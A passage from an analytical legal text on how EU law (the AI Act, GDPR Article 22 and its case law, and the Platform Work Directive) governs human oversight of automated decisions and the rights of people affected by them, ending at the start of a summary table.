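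Even a good trial requires deciding which errors to count. Suppose a fraud score flags 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. Officials clear 40 of the honest claimants but also 45 of the 900 whom the score flagged correctly. Their review raises the number of errors from 100 to 105, made up of 60 honest claimants still under suspicion and 45 fraudulent claims that got through. If every error counts equally, oversight has made the results slightly worse. But Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to address risks to people's rights, and the review cleared 40 honest people of wrongful suspicion, so it seems right to call this oversight helpful.

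There is no such easy choice in hiring, because moving one applicant up a shortlist moves another down. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the Act focuses only on automation bias, providers may have an incentive to encourage too much correction. Rejecting sound recommendations can cost the deployer money and may violate the rights of the people concerned.

Laux and Ruschemeier also show why there may be no agreed correct answer to measure against. In an example they take from other researchers, a tool selects candidates for interview, and its provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would have equalised the rates. The employer might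 reasonably consider the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier say that an overseer need not follow the provider's statistic and should look to EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on numbers.

Proving a failure in court would be difficult too. A single decision rarely shows automation bias, and re-running the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, including when officials made their decisions. If the provider chose not to log when the official opened a file, these experts would have little to examine.

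### Who judges compliance

Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers in seven of the eight high-risk areas of Annex III assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. No outside body has to test the override or watch an official use the system. The same procedure applies when a public body builds its own system, such as a welfare office that develops a fraud score.

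Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, but otherwise generally need an independent assessment body. A system that searches a crowd for a face therefore gets closer outside scrutiny than one that decides who loses unemployment benefit, although the benefit decision may do more harm to the person affected.

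Market surveillance authorities can investigate after a system is in use and fine a provider that failed its oversight duties. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This should deter the most obvious failures, such as a missing override. It is less likely to deter a provider whose system has every listed feature but who has never tested whether those features help, unless authorities adopt the stronger reading of "effectively".

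### The draft standard and other guidance

Harmonised standards, the technical standards that the Commission requested from Europe's standards bodies, will probably settle much of this in practice. Providers do not have to use them, but a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

The plan for the oversight standard has changed repeatedly. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists an early plan for a single document, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with comments closing in November 2024. By March 2026, ISS was listing a separate Part 3 on transparency and oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1, now covers only logging. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that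 draft, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. Before providers can rely on the standard, the drafting committee must address the comments and the Official Journal must cite the finished text.

The contents page of DIN's edition shows that the draft tries to fill several gaps in the law. It has clauses on how quickly people must be able to react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. One clause limits the residual risk in connection with measures left to deployers, which could stop providers from passing on more risk than they can manage. The draft groups oversight measures under the headings of retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to approval of every case before it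 takes effect, which AESIA recommends for decisions on aid.

The standard has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested in 2025 that empirical tests of each oversight scheme might be the gold standard, but they expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require them everywhere. They proposed that standards should at least refer to the current state of research, so that providers would have to keep up with it. If the final testing clause requires trials with realistic users, it would go a long way towards the stronger reading of the law. If it requires only a questionnaire, a provider could follow the standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity while knowing very little about how officials use its product.

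BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It also describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the same text will have to cover both insulin pumps and asylum tools. A separate international draft, which appears in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. It offers guidance, and following it would not by itself bring the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

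The Commission plans to issue its own guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, according to its list of planned work, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Its draft on classification, published in May, still described such guidance as a future addition, and no final version appears to have followed. Until one does, the Spanish guide is among the more detailed official aids, but it is already somewhat out of date. AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, and it still refers readers to Part 1 of the European standard for human oversight.

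## What deployers must do

An office that buys a fraud-scoring system has its own duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. It must use the system as the provider instructs, choose suitable people to oversee it, monitor how it performs, and stop using it if a risk appears. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the date these duties start but not the wording of Article 26.

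The exception for unchanged systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers, because it applies to "operators". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a reproduction of the Act's first chapter, defines that word to include both. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged recruitment tool first sold in 2026 may therefore never have to assign a trained overseer to it under Article 26.

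### Following the instructions

The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the provider's instructions when using the system, which makes those instructions close to legally binding. For example, if they require officials to open the income record before acting on a high score, an office that lets officials skip this step breaches the Act. If they require only "appropriate human judgement", it is hard to see how an office could breach them. The provider's wording can therefore determine how much the Act requires of every deployer that uses the system.

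To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An office that enters income records it hasn't updated for three years into a scoring system can't blame only the provider if the score is wrong.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these four words. The best available test is the list of abilities in Article 14, because someone who can't interpret or override an output clearly lacks at least one of the four.

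An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough for human oversight. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make because a chart shows who holds a post and little about what that person can do in it.

Competence is the ability to tell a good output from a bad one. An office could test this with 20 closed files whose correct outcomes it knows, including several that the system got wrong. An official who finds most of the errors and can explain how she spotted them is probably competent to oversee that system. Her grade and years of service are weaker evidence, because she may know benefits law thoroughly without knowing that the system scores seasonal work incorrectly.

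Training is easier to document. A useful record would show that the overseer trained on the current version of this system before her first live case, and practised on the kinds of mistakes it makes. A certificate from a general AI course does not show any of this.

The person overseeing the system has authority if her decisions stand. The office should have a written rule that lets her depart from the score without asking a manager, and case records showing that she has done so and the payment continued. The records matter more, because if managers reversed nine of her last ten overrides, she has little authority in practice, even with the rule. She also needs a way to get the whole system stopped, or at least the phone number of someone who can stop it.

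Support is the vaguest of the four requirements, and perhaps the most important. It could include time, access to the original records, a technical contact who replies the same day, and a manager who accepts that careful work is slower. An office can work out from its own figures whether an official has enough time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an official with seven and a half hours for casework can check 45 files a day. If the office gives her 90, she has only five minutes for each, even if its policy calls for careful review.

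### What the AI Act leaves to the office

The AI Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time per case. Under Article 26(3), the duties on instructions and oversight leave the deployer free to arrange its own staff and work when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. This seems to let an office decide how to carry out those measures but not whether to, so it does not seem to permit any caseload the office likes.

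If the provider's instructions call for ten minutes per file, an office that assigns an official 90 files a day breaches Article 26(1). If the instructions give no figure, an official or a regulator has to rely on the word "support" to argue that the workload is too high. Providers have a reason to leave the figure out, because a tool that needs ten minutes of checking per file is harder to sell as a way of saving staff time.

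The Act also doesn't expressly protect an official who gets a poor appraisal because she often overrides the score. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. This should help an official who reports that her office forbids overrides, but it may not help one who simply overrides more often than her colleagues. National law may do more, and Article 2(11) allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers better when employers use AI. A union could bargain for a rule that keeps override rates out of appraisals.

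The Act does not expressly forbid targets for how often officials override an AI system's scores. Suppose 12 of every 100 scores are wrong, and a manager questions anyone who overrides more than five. An official who spots every error must either leave seven of them in place or face the manager's questions. Such a ceiling looks incompatible with the "authority" that the Act requires overseers to have, and a court might well agree, but the office could reply that the official remained free to override any particular score. A minimum quota would be no better, because it would push officials to reverse correct scores.

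Article 96, as amended in July 2026, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. Caseloads and override targets would be obvious subjects for the guidelines.

### AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which a general course on AI may be enough to meet. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The duty has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not.

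The July 2026 amendment weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and Article 4 expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

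Article 26(2) remains stricter than Article 4. An office that offers its staff an optional webinar may have satisfied Article 4, but Article 26(2) requires the person who oversees a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

### Monitoring and suspending the system

Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

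"Reason to consider" does not require proof, so the threshold seems fairly low. A single wrong flag would probably not meet it, because the Act takes its concept of risk from product law, where a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A score that flags migrants at three times the rate their fraud record justifies would probably meet the threshold.

The duty to suspend the system falls on the organisation, so an official who notices such a pattern cannot suspend it herself unless her office has given her that power. The duty also covers only risks that arise when staff follow the instructions. If the danger arises because officials approve flags unread, against the instructions, the office is already in breach of Article 26(1), but on a literal reading it has no duty to suspend the system. A regulator would probably not accept this reading, since it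 would let a careless office keep running a system that a careful one had to stop.

Suspending a system is also expensive, because staff then have to process the claims by hand. An office that cut jobs after buying the tool has a strong incentive not to notice a risk.

Deployers must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically harmed. Police forces, however, need not disclose sensitive operational data, and banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

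Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A claimant who learns after eight months that a score counted against him may find that the logs no longer exist. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform affected people and sets special rules for police searches of recorded images.

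### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as amended, lists who must do so:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

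The duty to make an assessment covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. A supermarket that uses software to rank job applicants does not have to make one, but a city council that uses the same software does.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in line with the instructions, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

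The Article 27 assessment must describe human oversight but need not include evidence that the reviewer catches errors. An office can write that a trained official reviews every flag without mentioning that she has 90 files a day. The office must send its results to the market surveillance authority but needs no approval before it starts using the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, who is unlikely to know how many staff the office has. The office must update the assessment if any element changes, which would seem to include a staff cut that halves the time per file.

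Since July 2026, deployers may, for parts of the assessment, reuse or refer to material from their data protection impact assessment where this already meets the requirement. This avoids duplication but could encourage offices to treat fundamental rights as a matter of data protection.

### How organisations understand these duties

Many already treat them that way, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA based the report on 38 semi-structured interviews with providers, deployers and experts in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The interviews focused on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public.

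None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but they did not necessarily act on that awareness. One deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age but introduced no new process or policy. A deployer in asylum described it as an "unspoken premise" that its system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

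FRA found that organisations relied strongly on human oversight to reduce risks, despite having few examples and little evidence of effective measures. It concluded that oversight of outputs cannot be the sole solution and is not necessarily the most effective one. One interviewee, whose organisation provides and uses a health classification system in public benefits, first described the system as decision support, then conceded that "perhaps one just presses the button and accepts" what the AI suggests. The interviewee was unsure whether this affected the system's classification. Interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. A deployer that wrongly thinks its system is not high-risk won't know that Article 26 applies to it.

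The sample is small, and the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the duties applied. They show how much organisations still had to do, but not how many will comply. People who agree to talk to a rights agency may well be better informed than average, in which case the general picture would be worse.

### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities enforce deployers' duties. Data protection authorities do so for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum, border management and justice. FRA notes that some of these authorities already struggle with resources, partly because EU law keeps giving them new tasks.

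The July 2026 amendments divide enforcement in some cases between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not over deployers outside the provider's corporate group. If a welfare office bought such a system, the national authority would supervise the office and the AI Office would supervise the vendor. A national authority that suspected the vendor of a breach could ask the AI Office to act, and might wait up to four months for a decision.

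Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77. Since July 2026 they must request them through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. These bodies can still ask an office directly where other laws allow it. Article 77 covers only information created or kept under the AI Act, and the Act does not expressly require an office to record its caseloads or the time officials spend on each file.

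Under Article 99(4), a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum fine as a provider. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover, and the amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Article 99(4) does not list Article 4 on AI literacy or Article 27 on the impact assessment, so penalties for breaching them generally depend on national rules.

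Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent authorities may fine public bodies. Police forces, asylum offices and welfare agencies make some of the decisions that matter most to people's rights, yet in some countries they may face no fines. Regulators could still order them to correct a system or stop using it.

### Example: a job centre buys a profiling tool

Suppose that in 2028 a job centre buys a newly released tool that estimates how likely each jobseeker is to find work within six months. The tool recommends a website for people with high scores, regular meetings for those in the middle, and paid training for those with low scores. An adviser makes the final choice. Poland once profiled unemployed people in a broadly similar way. The tool should count as high-risk if the support is an essential public service. Its provider can't use the Article 6(3) exemption because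 the tool profiles people.

| Matter | What the provider owes | What the job centre owes |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | A conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | A fundamental rights impact assessment, registration of its use, and a check that the tool is registered |
| Data | Suitable data for training and testing | Relevant and sufficiently representative records, where it controls them |
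| Known errors | Reducing them by design and disclosing relevant limitations | Taking them into account in its impact assessment |
| Reading the score | A screen and explanations that advisers can interpret | Advisers with the necessary competence and training |
| Changing the recommendation | A working override | The authority and support to use it |
| Problems in use | Monitoring the tool after sale and correcting faults | Monitoring it as instructed, reporting risks and suspending use |
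| Records | Automatic logging | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

The provider and the job centre could both do everything in the table and jobseekers could still lose out. If the tool wrongly gives someone a high score, he is sent to the website and never meets an adviser, so nobody can notice the mistake. The provider has supplied an override and the job centre has trained its advisers, so neither has clearly failed unless the instructions call for checks on people sent to the website.

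The provider and deployer can also both miss a problem because neither is responsible for checking for it. Suppose a local factory closes, and the job centre's tool keeps rating the former workers as easy to place because its training data came from better years. The provider monitors average accuracy across 50 job centres and sees almost no change. The job centre monitors what the instructions mention, which might only be error messages and missing data.

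A third problem arises if a manager starts using the score to decide whose benefits to cut after a missed appointment. This breaches the instructions, and so Article 26(1), but it is unclear whether the job centre also becomes the provider. Article 25's rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. Its rule on substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the job centre hasn't changed the software. If neither rule applies, nobody has to assess whether the tool is fit for deciding sanctions.

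Finally, the provider may have tested the screen with volunteers, and the job centre may have described its oversight accurately in the impact assessment, but neither is clearly required to find out how often advisers in this job centre catch a wrong score. The job centre could partly close this gap in the purchase contract by requiring a log that shows each recommendation next to the adviser's choice, a stated checking time per file, and accuracy figures for its own region. Article 26 does not expressly require it to ask for any of these.

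## The affected person's rights to intervention, explanation and review

Providers and deployers answer to regulators for most of their duties. A market surveillance authority can act against a benefits office that overloads its staff, but a claimant whose payment an official wrongly stopped also needs individual rights. The claimant may have some under the GDPR and the AI Act. People who work through delivery or taxi apps may also have rights under the Platform Work Directive.

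To get a mistake corrected, the affected person has to know that an AI system played a part, understand what it did in their case and contest the result. Someone with the authority to change the result must then hear them, and the correction must come in time to help. Most of the rights to intervention, explanation and review cover only one or two of these steps.

### The rule against solely automated decisions

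Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22(1) of the GDPR as giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's unemployment benefit, for example, has legal effects. The GDPR's recitals give as examples recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 also covers software that only executes fixed rules.

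There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This right does not expressly cover decisions authorised by statute, the basis a public office would normally use to automate its work. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion. Under the recitals, the safeguards in such laws should include human intervention, but recitals are not binding, so a claimant largely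 depends on what the statute offers.

A claimant also has no right to human intervention under Article 22 if a person really took the decision. If an official reads the file properly and still wrongly suspends the payment, the claimant has to use whatever appeal national law provides.

The GDPR does not cover policing and criminal justice, where Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It forbids solely automated decisions with adverse effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention, so a suspect is better protected on this point than a benefit claimant is under the GDPR.

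### When human involvement is meaningful

Having someone click "approve" does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines that they revised in February 2018 and that their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

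The guidelines apply a similar standard to human intervention after a decision, but the reviewer must also consider any new information from the person affected. This could be the most useful part of the right. The reviewer can read the claimant's letter explaining that an unexplained deposit was a student loan, which the official who suspended the payment did not know.

The guidelines do not require the reviewer to form a view before seeing the system's output. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements that people form independently of a system from those they form through it, and argue that the value of a human check often depends on which kind of judgement the person makes. A reviewer who sees the original score first may well repeat any mistake the first official made.

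The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas in three judgments of 4 April 2023, two concerning Uber and one concerning Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one of the Uber cases, the company had closed the accounts of drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated and that at least two employees had to agree. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had and the drivers had had no chance to be heard.

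This approach puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. A driver can't find out what happened in an office in Kraków, but Uber could have produced training records or notes on each case. The same reasoning would help a claimant whose benefits office insists that a trained official looked at his file.

The other two judgments mainly concerned access to information. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data in automated decisions on matters such as fares, and Ola to explain its earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information. But in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers adequate information, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Uber may later have been fined €825 million. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an article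 on a marketing news site, links that fine to Article 22.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

Human involvement can also come too late, after another organisation has in effect made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the weighting and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

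In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The Court held that creating a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

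The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability. The score resulted from profiling, so it was produced automatically. Its effects were significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

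Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the duty to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR falls on the credit agency, not just the lender. People like OQ can therefore question the agency, but it may be the wrong body to question, because SCHUFA can correct a score but can't grant a loan.

The ruling suggests that a benefits office's fraud score may be an automated decision even if an official signs every suspension. This depends on how strongly the official relies on the score, and the Court set no numerical threshold. The pattern of outcomes was important evidence in SCHUFA, so how often officials override the score could matter in court, although this figure proves little alone and claimants rarely have it.

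The argument about a gap in protection is weaker when an office builds and uses its own score, because the office can explain both the score and the suspension. A court might therefore be less willing to treat the score as a separate decision. This would be unfortunate, since a flag from the office's own software can delay a payment just as long as one from someone else's.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

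In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost only €10 a month and CK's credit score was good. Knowing the score therefore could not have told her why she was refused.

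An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not given CK enough information. She then asked the Vienna city administration to enforce the ruling, but it refused because it thought the company had done enough. CK challenged the refusal, and a Viennese court asked the CJEU to interpret Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

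The CJEU held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because few people could use either. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, and this is close to the counterfactuals that AESIA recommends for aid officials.

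The Court reasoned that people can't effectively express their point of view or contest a decision under Article 22(3) without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. For example, if CK had learned that the check treated a recent change of address as a sign of risk, she could have shown that she had merely moved in with a relative.

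Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides the matter. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the judge sees the material in private.

The ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria. It gave her a right to an explanation of the logic but did not entitle her to a phone contract. Because the ruling concerns automated decisions, a claimant whose file an official examined properly cannot rely on this right, though he may still ask for his personal data under the GDPR.

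### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that changed the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council have not adopted the amendment, so the original Article 22 still applies.

The Commission's version would have presented fully automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to replacing a prohibition that had limited exceptions. Several member states also disliked the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council compromise appeared to drop it, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, shows that the compromise text kept the prohibition.

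The Council did keep a less conspicuous change, to the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, which may matter more in practice. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by effective but less intrusive means. A draft recital from May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) would allow an organisation to fully automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The organisation would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but the recital doesn't require it to compare them with a human decision.

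A bank could then let software refuse loans even when its staff have time to assess the applications. Applicants would still have a right to human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, but only those who asked for it would get it.

Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has adopted its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the package as a proposal on 10 November.

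### Notice and complaint under the AI Act

Several provisions of the AI Act also apply when a human takes the decision, so they cover some people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people that they are subject to such a system if it makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 26(11) imposes only a thin duty to inform people, with no deadline and no list of what the notice must contain. The recitals mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but one sentence late in a long application form might be enough. An office that tells every applicant it uses AI to check claims has arguably complied, but applicants still don't know whether the system flagged them. For police use, the Law Enforcement Directive's rules on information apply instead, and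 they allow states to delay or restrict information, for example to protect an investigation.

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the AI Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant need not be personally affected, so a union or charity could report a pattern across many cases. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervisory work and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 doesn't entitle complainants to a ruling on their own case.

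The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act. A data protection authority must inform them of the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months, and they can go to court if it fails to. In its 2023 position on the AI Act, Parliament wanted people to have a judicial remedy against the supervisory authority, but the final text has no such provision.

### Does Article 86 give a right to a new decision?

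Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if a deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

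Under Article 86, a claimant can ask for an explanation even if an official carefully reviewed their file. This makes the right broader than the one in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the office that took the decision, so claimants should not have to find out who produced the score. However, the office may know little more about the score than what is in the provider's instructions.

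Several limits reduce its value:

- It excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and national or EU law can restrict the right further.
- It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so people subject to solely automated decisions will mostly have to use the GDPR.
- It does not cover systems that are exempt under Article 6(3).
- Since it depends on a system being high-risk, it will be hard to use before the classification rules apply in December 2027. The exception for unchanged older systems seems to remove it for even longer.

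Suppose a claimant asks for an explanation and learns that the system flagged his claim because his income had risen by €3,000 in September. He sees that the system counted his student loan as income. He now has the evidence he needs, but Article 86 entitles him only to the explanation and does not require the office to reopen the file, hear him, or resume payments while it checks.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. One could argue that an explanation is pointless without a right to have mistakes corrected, but the recitals describe it as a basis on which people can exercise their rights, which implies that those rights come from elsewhere. Article 14 doesn't provide a right to a new decision either, because the ability to override or reverse an output belongs to the overseer, and the affected person can't demand that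 the overseer use it.

The claimant has to use a separate procedure to act on the explanation. Under Article 16 of the GDPR he can require the office to correct inaccurate personal data, such as the €3,000 entry, but a correction doesn't automatically undo the suspension. He will usually need to file an objection or appeal under national administrative law to do that. A rejected job applicant often has no equivalent procedure. She can sue if she suspects discrimination, but a recruiter who simply misjudged her CV doesn't have to look at it again.

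### The Platform Work Directive

People who work through apps have stronger formal rights. The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers companies that use automated systems to organise work such as food delivery or taxi rides. Its Articles 10 and 11, on oversight and review, protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to oversee how decisions taken or supported by automated systems affect workers, and to evaluate these effects at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or shows that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or ceasing to use it. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems but sets no deadline for examining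 the effects of individual decisions.

Platforms must also have enough staff for effective oversight. Overseers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the Directive protects them against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. The AI Act gives overseers no such express protection. Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract.

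Article 11 gives each worker the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

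The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where this isn't possible, pay adequate compensation. These rules also cover decisions that a system only supported, so a driver like those in the Amsterdam case would not first have to show that the Kraków team's role was a formality.

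Even so, the platform reviews its own decision, and Article 11 doesn't expressly require a different person to do it. The time limits can also conflict. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but two weeks from the original decision to correct an infringement. If a courier asks for a review ten days after the decision, a timely reply may arrive after the correction deadline. Article 11 also excludes people who count as business users under the EU's rules on online platforms, which have their own provisions on suspended accounts.

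Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has notified to the Commission, so a courier can check whether his country has acted. Older national laws may help, but they do not necessarily provide a review. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to inform works councils about algorithms that affect working conditions, which helps representatives more than a courier whose account has been closed.

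If a state misses the deadline, settled EU case law prevents the courier from enforcing the Directive directly against a private company. A national court must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and he may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither is likely to reopen his account within two weeks.

### Where each right stops

The table sets the rights against the steps from harm to correction.

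| Right | Steps it helps with | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
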